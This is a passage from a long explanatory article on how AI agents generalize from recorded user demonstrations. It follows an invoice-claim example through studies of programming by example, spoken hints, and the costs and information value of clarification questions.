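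Two further sets of runs would help interpret the result. In one, the tester tells the agent in writing to claim for the unpaid invoice, or for the newest one, to measure how often it picks the wrong row when it knows the rule. In the other, the agent gets the April request without any recording. If it chooses the unpaid invoice as often as it did with the recording, then the recording contributed nothing and the choice came from the agent's prior and the page. In one ICLWorld task about merging conflicting records, all three models tested without the rule still made the correct choice, which was to keep the newer values.

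Suppose that in 100 runs with the recording, the agent claims for the unpaid invoice 62 times and the newest 38 times. When told which of the two to use, it picks the other one 4% of the time. If q is the share of runs in which it follows the "unpaid" reading, o is the share in which it claims for the unpaid invoice, and s is the rate of slips, then:

o = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s, so q = (o − s) / (1 − 2s) = (0.62 − 0.04) / 0.92 ≈ 0.63

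The agent therefore generalizes wrongly 37% of the time for Ana, who always wants the unpaid invoice, and 63% of the time for Ben, who always wants the newest. If nine users in ten are like Ana, the overall rate is about 40%. If the newest invoice and the unpaid one also differ in only one month out of four, about 10% of monthly claims will be for the wrong invoice. The rate of wrong generalization thus depends on the agent, who its users are, and how often the possible readings of a demonstration lead to different actions.

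The tester should also have the agent write several skills from the same recording, for example 20 skills with five runs each. If runs with the same skill always agree but results differ between skills, the agent chose its reading when it wrote the skill. If runs with the same skill disagree, the skill allowed more than one reading and the agent chose during the run. If the agent always chooses when it writes the skill, the 100 runs amount to only 20 independent observations, and the margin of error on the 63% is about 21 percentage points instead of 9.

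Researchers would learn little about agents in general by testing one pair of readings on one page, so a benchmark would need many pairs. They could use the same March recording to test whether the agent treats £420 as the invoice total or a fixed allowance, and whether it files every claim under "Office" or looks up a category for each supplier. A benchmark made entirely of ambiguous recordings could show which readings an agent prefers, but it would exaggerate how often those preferences cause problems. To estimate how often real users are affected, researchers would also need a sample of real recordings from users who could explain what they meant.

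## What do further demonstrations and spoken explanations add?

The March recording left 32 candidate procedures. Suppose the user also records the claim for April, an ordinary month. Acme's invoice is again the top one, the newest and the only unpaid one, and it comes to less than £500. The user saves it as "Acme-April", files it under "Office" and submits the claim. The new file name rules out the literal text "Acme-March", but every other reading still fits, so 16 procedures remain. The second recording has settled only how to name the file, which an agent would probably have got right anyway.

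Now suppose April's unpaid invoice is a £640 bill from a firm called Birch, in the third row, below newer invoices. The user saves it as "Birch-April", files it under "Repairs" and leaves the claim as a draft. This recording settles all four choices. The table shows how many readings of each choice still fit.

| Choice | March only | March and an ordinary April | March and the Birch invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
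| Which invoice to claim for | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Whether the file name changes | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the category is always "Office" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Whether to submit every claim | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Procedures remaining | 32 | 16 | 1 |

The Birch invoice would be just as informative if the user had different habits. If she filed a repair bill under "Office" and submitted the £640 claim, the agent could rule out both that each supplier has its own category and that claims have a £500 limit.

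The 32 do not cover every doubt. The limit could be any amount above £420 and up to £640, or the user may have left the draft because a receipt was missing. Neither month shows what to do when two invoices are unpaid.

The variety of demonstrations therefore matters more than their number. If the newest invoice and the unpaid one differ in one month out of four, a user who records whatever comes up needs 11 more months for a 95% chance of including a month when they differ, while a user who knows what to look for needs only one. SMARTedit's array task also took so many demonstrations because the informative case came late.

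An early experiment with language-model agents also found that increasing the number of demonstrations alone helped only a little. In *AdaptAgent*, Verma, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested SeeAct, a web agent that ran on GPT-4o. On one set of unfamiliar websites, giving the agent one randomly chosen demonstration from a site raised its success rate on other tasks from the same site from 15.8% to 22.5%. They then compared one, three, five and ten demonstrations on 30 tasks, using a slightly improved version of the agent, and found that the gains soon leveled off.

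These demonstrations mainly taught the agent how a website works, since a written instruction gave the goal of each new task. The result gives reason to doubt that extra random recordings help, but it provides little evidence about whether a well-chosen one would. Later tests, including those of UI-Mate and Work2Skill, mostly gave the agent a single recording. No one seems to have tested whether a current agent benefits from a second recording chosen to distinguish between two interpretations of the first. The closest evidence is from the GPT-3 study described earlier, where replacing examples with the same number of more informative ones shifted the model's choice of rule.

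### Do people choose informative examples?

To choose the Birch invoice on purpose, a user has to imagine how the agent might misread March and then find a case where the misreadings give different results. In *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example*, a dissertation about a system called VESPY, Lee (2017) tested whether inexperienced users could do something similar. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used a simplified system. They typed inputs and outputs into a table, adding intermediate steps where necessary, until the system found exactly one program for each step.

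Of the 161 people who started the tutorials, 137 reached the five main tasks and 30 finished the study. Most of the 30 had no programming knowledge or knew only basic concepts. They succeeded on two-thirds of the main tasks.

One task was to keep the numbers that aren't divisible by 4. The starting example turned 1, 4, 5 into 1, 5, which also fits "keep the odd numbers". An example containing a 2 would separate the two rules. Eight participants needed several attempts to work this out, and three of them gave up. Another task was to sort numbers. The starting example turned 1, −1 into −1, 1, which also fits "reverse the list", so participants had to add an example with at least three numbers that weren't in reverse order.

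Lee counted 246 mistakes and described seven types:

- Missing steps (92), where the system couldn't get from one row of the table to the next in a single operation.
- Ambiguous examples (29), which fitted more than one program.
- Inconsistent or unsupported values (28), such as "FTFT" instead of a list of true and false values separated by commas.
- Unnecessary steps (15).
- Formulas in place of example values (11), such as "Input+1".
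- Wrong programs (3), where the system found one program for each step but the whole didn't do the task.
- Empty examples (2).

These counts add up to only 180, although they include all 63 mistakes that participants never fixed.

Missing steps should be less of a problem for a web agent, because a recording includes the intermediate steps, but ambiguity could well be a bigger one. The participants had a written statement of the rule, could make up any input they liked, and could see how many programs fitted. Even so, in 18 of the 29 ambiguous cases they gave only one example. Someone recording an expense claim may never have put the rule into words, can use only the invoices in the portal, and can't see how many possible procedures remain.

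Some participants received more specific messages, including a request for more examples when several programs fitted those already given. On the divisibility task, 93% of them succeeded, compared with 53% of those who saw only the basic messages. But Lee had no logs from the people who dropped out, and a follow-up with 133 participants found no significant effect of feedback messages on success.

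People may also prefer to state a simple rule rather than demonstrate it. In an earlier study, Lee had 16 amateur programmers solve problems either by giving examples or by choosing the operations directly. Giving examples was significantly faster for problems that took several steps, but generally not for one-step problems. One participant asked, "why should I type correct outcomes when I can program it easily?" The choice of invoice is similar, because a user can just say "the unpaid one", while demonstrating that rule might take months.

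### Pointing and talking during a demonstration

Users of Gamut, the game-building system described earlier, could point to what mattered, which McDaniel calls giving a focus hint. When a user demonstrated a character following a path, she highlighted the path, and Gamut then considered only rules that connected the character to it. Cima, a system for recognizing patterns in text, also accepted negative hints, which marked things to ignore. If something important wasn't visible in the game, such as whose turn it was, a Gamut user could draw an object to represent it in the margin around the game.

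In the invoice example, highlighting the word "Unpaid" while clicking the row would reduce the 32 procedures to eight. It wouldn't show whether the date also mattered, but a negative hint on the date would. The £500 limit appears nowhere on the page, so the user would have to write it down, much as Gamut's users did in the margin. McDaniel stresses that hints depend on the user knowing how the behavior works, because the system can't supply a rule the user doesn't know.

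PLOW, short for Procedure Learning On the Web, used speech for the same purpose. Jung, Allen and colleagues, in *Going beyond PBD*, a 2009 workshop paper, explain how it learned web tasks from a single demonstration with a running commentary. PLOW relied partly on grammar to separate parameters from constants, as in this lesson on finding hotels:

| The user's words | The user's action | PLOW's inference |
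|---|---|---|
| "Let me show you how to find hotels near an address" | None yet | Hotels are the output, and the address is an input that can change |
| "Put hotels" | Types "hotels" | The text is a constant, because the user said exactly what she typed |
| "Put the zipcode" | Types "32502" | The value comes from the address, because "the" refers back to something and addresses contain zip codes |

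By the same logic, a user who types "Office" and says "put Office" indicates that the value is constant, while one who says "put the category" suggests that it depends on something else. Few users would realize that the wording matters. A language model can interpret these cues less rigidly, and Claude's recorder already accepts narration, but the user still has to say something that distinguishes the two meanings.

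Speech also let users describe conditions and loops that one demonstration couldn't show. A user could highlight some search results, say "Here is a list of results", and demonstrate what to do with one of them. PLOW applied the same steps to the others, and the user could correct any errors. The user could also tell PLOW when to stop, for example after two pages or once the hotels were more than two miles away.

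Independent evaluators gave PLOW 2.82 out of 4 in 2006 and 3.27 in 2007, above the project's goals both times, and the people who tested it preferred it to the other systems. The scores don't show how much the commentary contributed to these results.

In *APPINITE*, Li, Labutov and colleagues (2018) had users describe data in ordinary language. Krosnick and Oney explain in *ParamMacros* that APPINITE built a graph of the elements on a screen, with their meanings and positions, and used it to work out which element the user's words referred to. The system could then use a phrase such as "the unpaid invoice" as the rule for choosing an element, instead of guessing the user's reason from a click.

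In ParamMacros, the user marks the parameters herself. She might start with the question "How many home runs did Vladimir Guerrero Jr. have?" and highlight "home runs" and the player's name as the parts that can change. The system suggests alternatives from the web page, such as other players and statistics, and she demonstrates how to find one answer.

In a study with 12 participants, most found it easy to mark a question's parameters, but they differed in how far they generalized. All five people who worked on a question about the rating of the movie *Nomadland* marked the title, but only three also marked "rating". Two of the 12 participants said they weren't sure how finely to divide a question. Marking the right words also didn't guarantee the right program. In one task with the parameters already marked, participants' programs gave the correct rating for some movies and the next movie's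 rating for others.

Krosnick and Oney also describe a coincidence similar to the one in March. Suppose a question asks for one statistic about the player who leads in another statistic. If the user demonstrates it with "Hits" in both places, the demonstration doesn't show the system which of the two determines the answer. Choosing two different statistics avoids the problem, but the user has to notice it first.

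SemanticOn added conditions to WebRobot, the loop-finding tool described earlier. A user who wants only certain pictures or passages can describe them in a sentence, or highlight part of one and choose from suggested conditions. The program then keeps items that are similar enough in meaning. In *SemanticOn*, Pu, Fu and colleagues tested the tool with ten people, who averaged 4.6 years of coding experience, on four tasks with 15 items each. The participants' programs and corrections together sorted about 81% of the items correctly. Keeping every item would have scored 52%, because 31 of the 60 belonged in the results.

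Participants' first version of a condition was often incomplete, and nine of the ten added to theirs during these tasks. One remarked that the right words "might not specifically come to mind". Two noticed errors but didn't fix them because it took too much effort and the task didn't require accuracy.

A follow-up system, *DiLogics* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), linked written requests to demonstrated actions. Ten people without web automation experience received lists of requests, such as food orders with special instructions. After a user demonstrated two orders, DiLogics reused those actions for later instructions with a similar meaning and prompted the user for another demonstration when nothing matched. It completely fulfilled 91.2% of the requests.

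Nine of the ten users had to reword some instructions, for example changing "lactose intolerant" to "remove dairy products". Even with the clearer wording, DiLogics could generalize wrongly. If the user had demonstrated a similar instruction by ticking "no cheese", it would tick only "no cheese" for a new dish, even if the dish also contained milk. The researchers wrote the original requests, so the study doesn't show how precisely people would phrase their own.

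### How many examples is a description worth?

Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measure the value of a description by the number of examples it can replace. They study a numerical task in which a learner has to discover d unknown weights, one for each input, that determine an output. Each of their demonstrations is a random input with its output, so it is closer to programming by example than to a recording. A description gives an estimate of the weights. Its precision is c = 1/τ², where τ is the typical distance between an estimated weight and the true one. The value of a description to a learner who already has n examples is:

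ESSₙ = n* − n

ESS stands for effective sample size, and n* is the number of examples that alone would give the same average error as the description and n examples together.

If the learner knows almost nothing else, a correct description of every weight has an average error of d/c, and t examples have an average error of d/(t − d − 1). Setting these equal gives:

t = c + d + 1

With five weights and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. The extra six (d + 1, where d is the number of weights) arise because random examples give more information about some weights than others, while the description covers them all equally well. This advantage disappears as examples accumulate and their coverage evens out. After 100 examples, the description is worth 103 further examples, and its value eventually settles just below 100.

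That decline in the count is small, but the practical benefit falls much more. In the paper's illustration, with no examples, the description cuts the average error from 50 to 0.05. After 100 examples, the error is already about 0.05, and the description only halves it.

A partial description can become more valuable as examples accumulate. A description that covers three of the five weights is worth only 3.2 examples at first, because the two weights it omits cause nearly all the error. After 100 examples have made those two weights clear, the description is worth 44 examples.

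In the invoice example, suppose the user says only that she always claims for the unpaid invoice. The March recording leaves 32 possible procedures, and her remark cuts them to eight, so an agent choosing at random would be right one time in eight instead of one in 32. Now suppose she also records a £640 Birch invoice, which she files under "Repairs" and leaves as a draft. Like the March invoice, it is the top, newest and only unpaid one. The two recordings alone would leave three procedures, which choose the "top", "newest" or "unpaid" invoice, and her remark rules out the first two. If she had stated all four rules at the start, the second recording could only have confirmed them.

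The value of a description also depends on how likely it is to be about the right task. If there is a 10% chance that the description in the numerical example is about a different task, it is worth at most 4.7 examples to a learner who has seen no examples, however specific it is, because the learner can't yet tell whether to trust it. After 100 examples, the same description, with a precision of 100, is worth another 83.5 examples, because the learner can check it against those already seen.

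Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models on a simpler problem, predicting the next number in a series with an unknown average. One description of the average was as precise as 36 examples. With reasoning turned off, none of the five models tested got even a third of the value an ideal predictor would. With reasoning on, four of six models predicted almost as well as the ideal. When the prompt included a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 used the warning properly only with reasoning on. This suggests that an agent should reason before it combines a user's explanation with a recording. But these prompts gave the precision and reliability as numbers, which people narrating an expense claim don't do.

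### What if the explanation is wrong?

Li, Radensky and colleagues (2019) found in *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* that users often gave unclear or ambiguous instructions, especially for conditions. A user might say that "large claims" need approval without giving the £500 limit. Explanations can also leave things out. If the user carefully explains the invoice, the file name and the category but doesn't mention approval, approval may look settled too, and the agent could easily conclude that there is no limit.

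Demonstrations can fill some of these gaps. *A formal framework for combining natural instruction and demonstration for end-user programming* (Fritz and Gil, 2011) uses them to resolve ambiguities and omissions in instructions. Some things are much easier to show than to describe, such as how a door should swing open in a 3D scene. In *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2027), 12 people created such movements. They reported finishing 89% of the tasks when they could speak, point and demonstrate with their hands, but 47% with speech alone. The study didn't establish a difference in accuracy, so the demonstrations may have helped people finish without making the results more correct.

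An explanation can also be wrong. A user who means the unpaid invoice might say "I'm claiming for the latest invoice" because her unpaid invoice is usually also the latest. An agent should therefore treat her explanation as evidence, not proof. Suppose 80% of users who want the newest invoice would say "latest", and so would 10% of those who want the unpaid one. With the earlier probabilities of 0.30 for "newest" and 0.40 for "unpaid", and considering only those two readings, her remark raises the probability of "newest" from 43% to 86%, which leaves a 14% chance that she meant the unpaid one.

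The March recording can't expose the mistake, because the invoice she clicked was both the latest and the one she meant. A recording from a month like the one with the Birch invoice in the third row could expose it, since she might say "latest" again while clicking an older invoice. An agent that always put her words first, as Work2Skill does with written task instructions, would ignore the click that could correct them, while one that always trusted the click could learn from a misclick. When her words and her click conflict, the agent has good reason to ask her which invoice she meant.

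## When should the system ask the user, and what should it ask?

A system asks the user a clarification question to decide between candidate procedures. After the March recording, for example, an agent could ask "Did you pick this invoice because it was unpaid?" instead of guessing. But a short recording leaves so many choices open that answering a question about each could take longer than filing the claim by hand. The agent needs a way to tell which choices are worth asking about and which question would settle them fastest.

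### When a question is worth the interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats whether to ask the user as a matter of expected benefits and drawbacks. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft system that scanned a user's email for meetings to schedule. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and drafted the appointment when it was high.

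Leaving questions aside for a moment, the choice is between acting and waiting:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

expected utility of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

Here u measures how good each outcome is for the user. The two are equal at a threshold p*, above which acting is better:

p* = C / (C + B)

C is the harm of acting when the user didn't want the action, and B is the benefit of acting when the user did, both compared with waiting. If a wrong expense claim costs £30 to put right and a correct one saves £5 of work, p* is 30/(30 + 5), or about 86%. In the earlier example, the agent gave "unpaid" a probability of only 40%, so it shouldn't submit a claim on that guess alone.

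A question is worth asking if the loss it should avert is larger than the cost of the interruption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's reading is wrong, each wrong filing costs £30, and twelve go through before anyone notices. The expected loss is:

0.10 × £30 × 12 = £36

If answering costs the user £1 in time and attention, the agent should ask. At these stakes, it should ask whenever the chance of being wrong is above 1 in 360 (about 0.3%).

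The expected loss from guessing depends heavily on how long an error would go unnoticed. If the user spots the first wrong claim, the expected loss is £3. If the competing readings pick different invoices in only three months of the year, it is £9. If the error is a badly named file that the user notices at once and renames for 50p, it is 5p, so the agent should guess. These figures also assume that the user answers correctly. If answers would prevent only half the errors, the question is worth half as much.

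The agent also has to decide when to ask. If it asks right after the recording, the user probably remembers why she clicked, but the possible readings of her clicks may never lead to different actions, as in many of the WebRobot tasks. If it waits until "unpaid" and "newest" select different rows, the answer will matter for a real invoice, but the user may be asleep or in a meeting.

If the user didn't reply to a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely she was to want the service. Horvitz also recommends doing less when the system is unsure. For example, if LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, an agent that gets no reply about an invoice could leave the claim as a draft.

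### Which question tells the agent most

Suppose the four readings of the row the user clicked ("top", "newest", "from Acme" and "unpaid") are equally likely. The information in an answer is measured in bits, where one bit is what someone learns from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each reading fully determines the answer, the expected information is the entropy of the answer:

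H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over every possible answer a

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a. The table compares three questions the agent could ask.

| Question | How it divides the four readings | Information |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you pick it because it was unpaid?" | 1 and 3 | 0.81 bits |
| "Which would you claim for?", on a page where a paid invoice is top and newest and Acme's is unpaid | 2 and 2 | 1 bit |
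| "Which would you claim for?", on a page where each reading selects a different row | 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 2 bits |

The April list sorted by amount, from the test proposed earlier, is a page of the last type. One click on an invoice there would be enough to identify the correct reading, while asking about the readings one at a time would take 2.25 questions on average. Choosing an invoice is probably also easier for the user than explaining a choice she made without much thought.

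*Information-theoretic User Interaction* (Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues, 2020) calls the general version of this the significant questions problem. Given a set of candidate programs, the questions it may ask and the possible answers, the system needs a plan that chooses each question based on the answers so far and always identifies the right program. The best plan needs the fewest questions in the worst case. For finding a position in a sorted list, that plan is binary search, which halves the possibilities with each question. In general, however, finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large case.

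Tiwari and colleagues therefore use a greedy method, which chooses the best next question without planning further ahead. Because each program determines the answer to each question q:

expected uncertainty after asking q = current uncertainty − H(answer to q)

The best next question is the one whose answer the system can least predict. Choosing questions this way may not give the shortest possible sequence, but the system learns as much as it can from each one.

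The method was applied to programs that transform text, like those FlashFill learns. The system shows the user an item from their own data, and the user types the correct output. Since 10²⁰ programs may fit a single example, the system works with a sample that mixes the highest-ranked programs with random ones. It also groups similar items and considers asking about only a few from each group. It stops asking when the top-ranked programs give the same output for the item it would have asked about next.

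The tests covered 791 tasks and used a simulated user who always answered correctly. When the system asked nothing, the user had to find 4,840 wrong outputs in total. A version without the grouping stopped too early only 3 times, but it asked 5,082 needless questions about items that the current program already handled correctly. A version that grouped items by their outputs asked 276 needless questions and stopped too early 193 times. It finished 690 tasks within three rounds, compared with 109 when the user had to find the errors. Grouping by outputs seems the better compromise for a spreadsheet column that the user can scan, but a few more needless questions would be worthwhile for claims that nobody checks.

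Counting bits treats all mistakes as equally bad, though. If the agent is evenly split on whether the file name should change and on whether large claims need approval, asking about either would yield one bit, but submitting an unapproved claim is probably much worse than misnaming a file. An agent should therefore rank its questions by the loss they would prevent, and use bits only to choose between questions with similar stakes.

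### Browsing the programs or answering questions

In *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (2015), Mayer, Soares and colleagues compared asking users questions with the more direct method of letting them look through the candidate programs. They built both methods into FlashProg, a tool that extracts data from documents after the user highlights a few examples.

The browsing method, program navigation, shows the top-ranked program in English. The user can click on part of it to see up to five alternatives and how many highlights each would add or remove. FlashProg can swap one part without changing the rest because it stores its candidate programs in a version space algebra, as SMARTedit did.

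With conversational clarification, FlashProg instead finds disagreements between programs for the user. It makes ten rival programs by replacing parts of the top-ranked one, then runs them on the user's document. At the first place where a rival's result differs, it asks the user whether to highlight one piece of text, the other, or nothing. FlashProg adds the answer as a new example and learns again. In one illustration, a user extracting authors from a bibliography chooses between "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards". In the study, no field took more than five rounds.

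Twenty-nine people aged 19 to 34, all but one with programming experience, extracted data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log of biology experiments. Each person did one task with the basic interface, one with program navigation added and one with clarification added. Three groups used different pairings of tasks and interfaces. Mayer and colleagues counted errors only in values they had chosen in advance as needing attention, 6 in the bank list, 13 in the Amazon results and 12 in the biology log. If they had counted every wrong value, missing one record in the biology log would have added more than 140 errors to a person's score.

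Participants made significantly fewer errors with clarification than with the basic interface (p = 0.01). Navigation seemed to help too, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.06), and the two methods didn't differ significantly. Neither affected how long the tasks took.

Participants rated the clarification questions more useful than navigation, with averages of 5.4 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale. Fifteen people rated clarification higher, and four rated navigation higher. When each feature was available, 27 of the 29 participants used clarification but only 13 opened the program viewer, and nine of those 13 didn't report trying its alternatives. One person found the program "quite understandable" but couldn't tell how to change it. This surprised the researchers, because users of earlier tools had asked to see the programs. They suggest that navigation may have reduced errors partly because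 people spent longer looking at the screen.

More than 50 other people dropped out of the study, although the error counts include the tasks they completed. Those who finished may have been more patient with questions than most users.

Every question concerned the document in front of the user, which is the more important limitation for agents. Participants were somewhat more confident in their results with clarification (p = 0.07), but no more inclined to trust the program on other inputs. Their caution was justified because a program can handle all of one file correctly and fail on the next. An agent that has seen only the March page is in a harder position than FlashProg. All its candidates select the same row on that page, so there is no disagreement to ask about. To find one, it would have to look for an older list in the portal, make up a sample page, or wait for the April page.

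### Asking about concepts and conditions

A sample page helps less when the agent doesn't know that a condition exists. With PUMICE, a phone agent that Li and colleagues presented in 2019, the user first describes the task and its conditions aloud in broad terms. PUMICE then asks about each unclear concept, and about anything unclear in the user's explanation, until every part refers to something it can already interpret or something visible in an app. Users can define a value by pointing to it on the screen and teach a new action by demonstrating it. PUMICE keeps these definitions for later tasks.

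For example, a user might use the method to teach an agent to handle expense claims. She says that large claims need approval, and the agent asks what counts as large. She opens a claim form, points to the total and says "more than £500". The agent asks how to request approval, and she demonstrates. Then it asks what to do with the other claims.

When people describe a task that depends on a condition, they often leave out what should happen otherwise. "Play upbeat music until 8pm", for instance, doesn't specify what to play afterwards. Before building PUMICE, Li and colleagues had 58 people, 41 of them non-programmers, describe conditional tasks such as playing different music at different times of day. Of the 39 descriptions they checked for this omission, 18% lacked an expected "otherwise", even though every sample answer the participants had seen contained one.

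Participants also described conditions more precisely when they could see the relevant app. A third of those without a screenshot used a vague concept such as "daytime", compared with 9% of those who saw a screenshot with an arrow pointing to the relevant information. Agents that learn from recordings already have the screenshots, so an agent could show the user the claim form with £420 highlighted and ask whether she would have done anything differently for a larger amount.

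In a lab study, ten people, including some with little or no programming experience, used PUMICE to create procedures for four tasks. A current language model would need to ask the user fewer questions than PUMICE did, since its training data covers facts such as which days are the weekend. It would still have to ask what "large" means at a particular company.

### Finding a good question with a language model

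FlashProg and the system built by Tiwari and colleagues could look for a dividing question because they had many candidates to divide. A language model that has written a single skill has nothing to compare it with. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, have the model create a temporary set of candidates:

1. The model generates a varied sample of solutions that fit everything the user has specified so far.
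2. It generates several possible questions.
3. For each question, the model or another program works out what the answer would be if each solution were the right one.
4. The system asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly and adds the user's answer to the requirements.

Kobalczyk and colleagues reason that models should be better at producing solutions than clarification questions, because their training data contains many more solutions than good questions. They also treat all the sampled solutions as equally likely, because a model's preferences may not match a particular user's.

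The first test was a guessing game in which the model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. The score ran from 0, if the right animal wasn't among the model's ten guesses, to 10, if the model ranked it first. GPT-4o-mini scored 5.5 when simply prompted for the most informative question and 6.8 with the new method. When the system weighted the sampled animals by the model's own probabilities, the score fell to 6.0. Scores also fell for the other two models tested, which supports the decision to ignore those probabilities.

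The programming tests are closer to learning a procedure. The model got an incomplete description of a program and could ask four questions, either yes-or-no questions about whether a given input should produce a given output or open questions about what output an input should produce. The table shows the percentage of the model's programs that passed hidden tests, first when the system used the model's questions directly and then when it selected the most informative of five questions.

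| Benchmark and model | No questions | Yes-or-no: direct → selected | Open: direct → selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 44–47 | 70.8 → 85.6 | 75.9 → 85.0 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 70–71 | 79.6 → 81.5 | 83.5 → 83.8 |
| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 31–33 | 62.4 → 71.3 | 69.7 → 77.3 |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 35–36 | 62.9 → 75.3 | 75.1 → 87.2 |

Selection helped in every case, by 0.3 to 14.8 points. The more capable GPT-4o-mini gained little on HumanEval, where it already did well, but about 12 points on the harder APPS problems. Some of the overall improvement probably came from the examples making the programs easier to write rather than from resolving an ambiguity. The answers were always right because they came from running a correct program. The models are also old, and a current one may well ask better questions without help.

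To use the method on a recording, an agent could write 20 different skills that all reproduce the March claim, then try them on sample pages. Suppose 12 of them select the unpaid invoice, 6 the newest and 2 the one from Acme. Asking the user whether the invoice has to be from Acme would give 0.47 bits of information, and asking whether it has to be unpaid would give 0.97. Asking the user to pick a row on a page where the three rules select different rows would give 1.30.

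Many of the 20 skills might differ only in wording, so the agent should first group those that do the same thing. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) describes a database tool that does this. The tool takes an ambiguous request such as "Show all the action movies and romantic comedies lasting 2 hours", has GPT-4o write 50 possible queries, and groups those that return similar results. It then asks yes-or-no questions about the features that best separate the groups. In simulated tests, after three to five questions, the remaining queries often did essentially the same thing.

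Twelve people who knew some SQL, the language of the queries, tried the tool on five requests. Four said they hadn't noticed that a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives. One realized only then that "lasting two hours" could mean exactly two hours or longer. Five found a version they liked better than their own. But seven couldn't find their original interpretation in at least one task, and when prompted to consider the alternatives, they settled on a different one. This is harmless for someone exploring a film database, but a user who settled for a plausible substitute while teaching an agent her company's expense policy would be approving a wrong generalization.

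In *Navi-plus*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents that operate phone apps and websites can learn when to ask. They used language models to remove one detail, such as a delivery method, from each written task and to write a question and answer about it. They then trained two small agents with an added "ask" action. On Android tasks, the larger agent got 67.6% of steps right with the full instruction, 59.6% with the detail missing, and 67.2% when it could ask for the missing detail. It completed 24.2%, 16.7% and 23.1% of whole tasks in those three conditions, respectively.

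About 94% of the agents' questions came at a suitable point, but the published scores imply that the agents asked only 42% to 45% of the questions they should have. Because the test used fixed records of each task, the agents may have received answers to questions they never asked. The recovery is therefore better evidence that the missing details matter than that an agent would ask for them.

These three studies started from a written request, where a missing detail tends to be easy to notice. If the request doesn't specify a delivery method, the agent reaches the delivery field and has nothing to enter. In a recording, the user has already filled in every field, so the agent can copy or adapt each value without noticing that it needed to ask.

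The 2026 systems that learn from recordings mostly rely on checks other than asking the user. For example, *Work2Skill* takes a closer look at the recording, *UI-Mate* uses corrections from the user, and *AppAgent-Claw* uses corrections from a reviewer. There seems to be no published test of whether targeted questions reduce wrong generalizations from a recorded web task.

### When asking doesn't help

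A question can only distinguish between the readings the system has generated. FlashProg bases its questions on ten candidate programs and PleaSQLarify on about 50 queries, and the user's intention may not be among them. In the April list sorted by amount, the caterer's invoice is the only unpaid one, but at £240 it is also the cheapest. If the user always claims for the cheapest invoice first, and Acme's was the cheapest in March, she will click the caterer's. The agent will then wrongly conclude that she wanted the unpaid one, and will be more confident in that rule than before it asked.

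A sample page can partly guard against this by including rows that none of the candidates would select, such as a paid invoice for £90. If the user picks that row, the agent at least learns that its list of candidates is incomplete and can generate more. An option like FlashProg's "nothing" gives her another way to reject every candidate.

Users may also answer carelessly. Asked "Did you pick it because it was unpaid?", they may say yes just because the invoice was unpaid, even if they picked it for another reason. Suppose everyone who meant "unpaid" says yes, and so do 30% of those who meant something else. With four equally likely readings, a yes then raises the probability of "unpaid" from 25% to only 53%, and the question yields 0.34 bits instead of the 0.81 it would yield if everyone answered accurately. Such a question would have been nearly worthless with Peridot's users, who tended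 to approve whatever the system suggested.

Unreliable answers also undermine the rule of asking whatever is hardest to predict. If a user answers at random, her answer is as unpredictable as possible and contains no information about what she meant. The system should instead subtract the unpredictability that would remain even if it knew her intention:

information = H(answer) − H(answer | reading)

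For simplicity, Kobalczyk and colleagues leave wrong answers and "I don't know" out of their model. Showing users a sample page will probably lead to fewer wrong answers than asking a yes-or-no question because they can't just say yes, although some might still click the top row out of habit.

The hardest case is an agent that has missed a possible reading of the demonstrations. When the stakes are high, an overconfident agent may still have reason to ask. In the earlier example, an agent that is 99% sure of its reading still faces an expected loss of £3.60, so a £1 question is worth asking. But if the readings it compares don't include one where claims over £500 need approval, it has no probability for that rule to put into the calculation.

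Language models have often failed to ask even when an obvious detail was missing. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 chat models 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information, and scored them on whether they asked for it. The models averaged 24.2 out of 100, and 12 of the older ones scored below 10. The newest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, lowered its score. Newer models ask more often, but the phone agents that Ning and colleagues tested in 2026 still sometimes guessed.

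An agent could look for ambiguities it has missed by writing several skills from the same recording and comparing them. Differences would be a good reason to ask the user, but the recording may be ambiguous even if the skills all agree. A model with a strong bias towards "newest" might write that rule 20 times even though the recording fits "unpaid" just as well. For procedures that spend money or send messages, designers could have the agent always ask how the user chose the item and when it should stop without submitting, even if it hasn't noticed a problem. At £1 each, those two questions would cost far less than the £36 expected loss.

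## How can a system reveal a wrong generalization before or during a run?

A system can show the user what it has learned and let her look for mistakes, instead of asking her a question. Suppose an agent has learned from the March recording to claim for the newest invoice, but the user wants the unpaid one. Both rules select Acme's invoice on the March page, so a display based on that page will help her only if it shows which rule the agent learned.

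### Marking the next item

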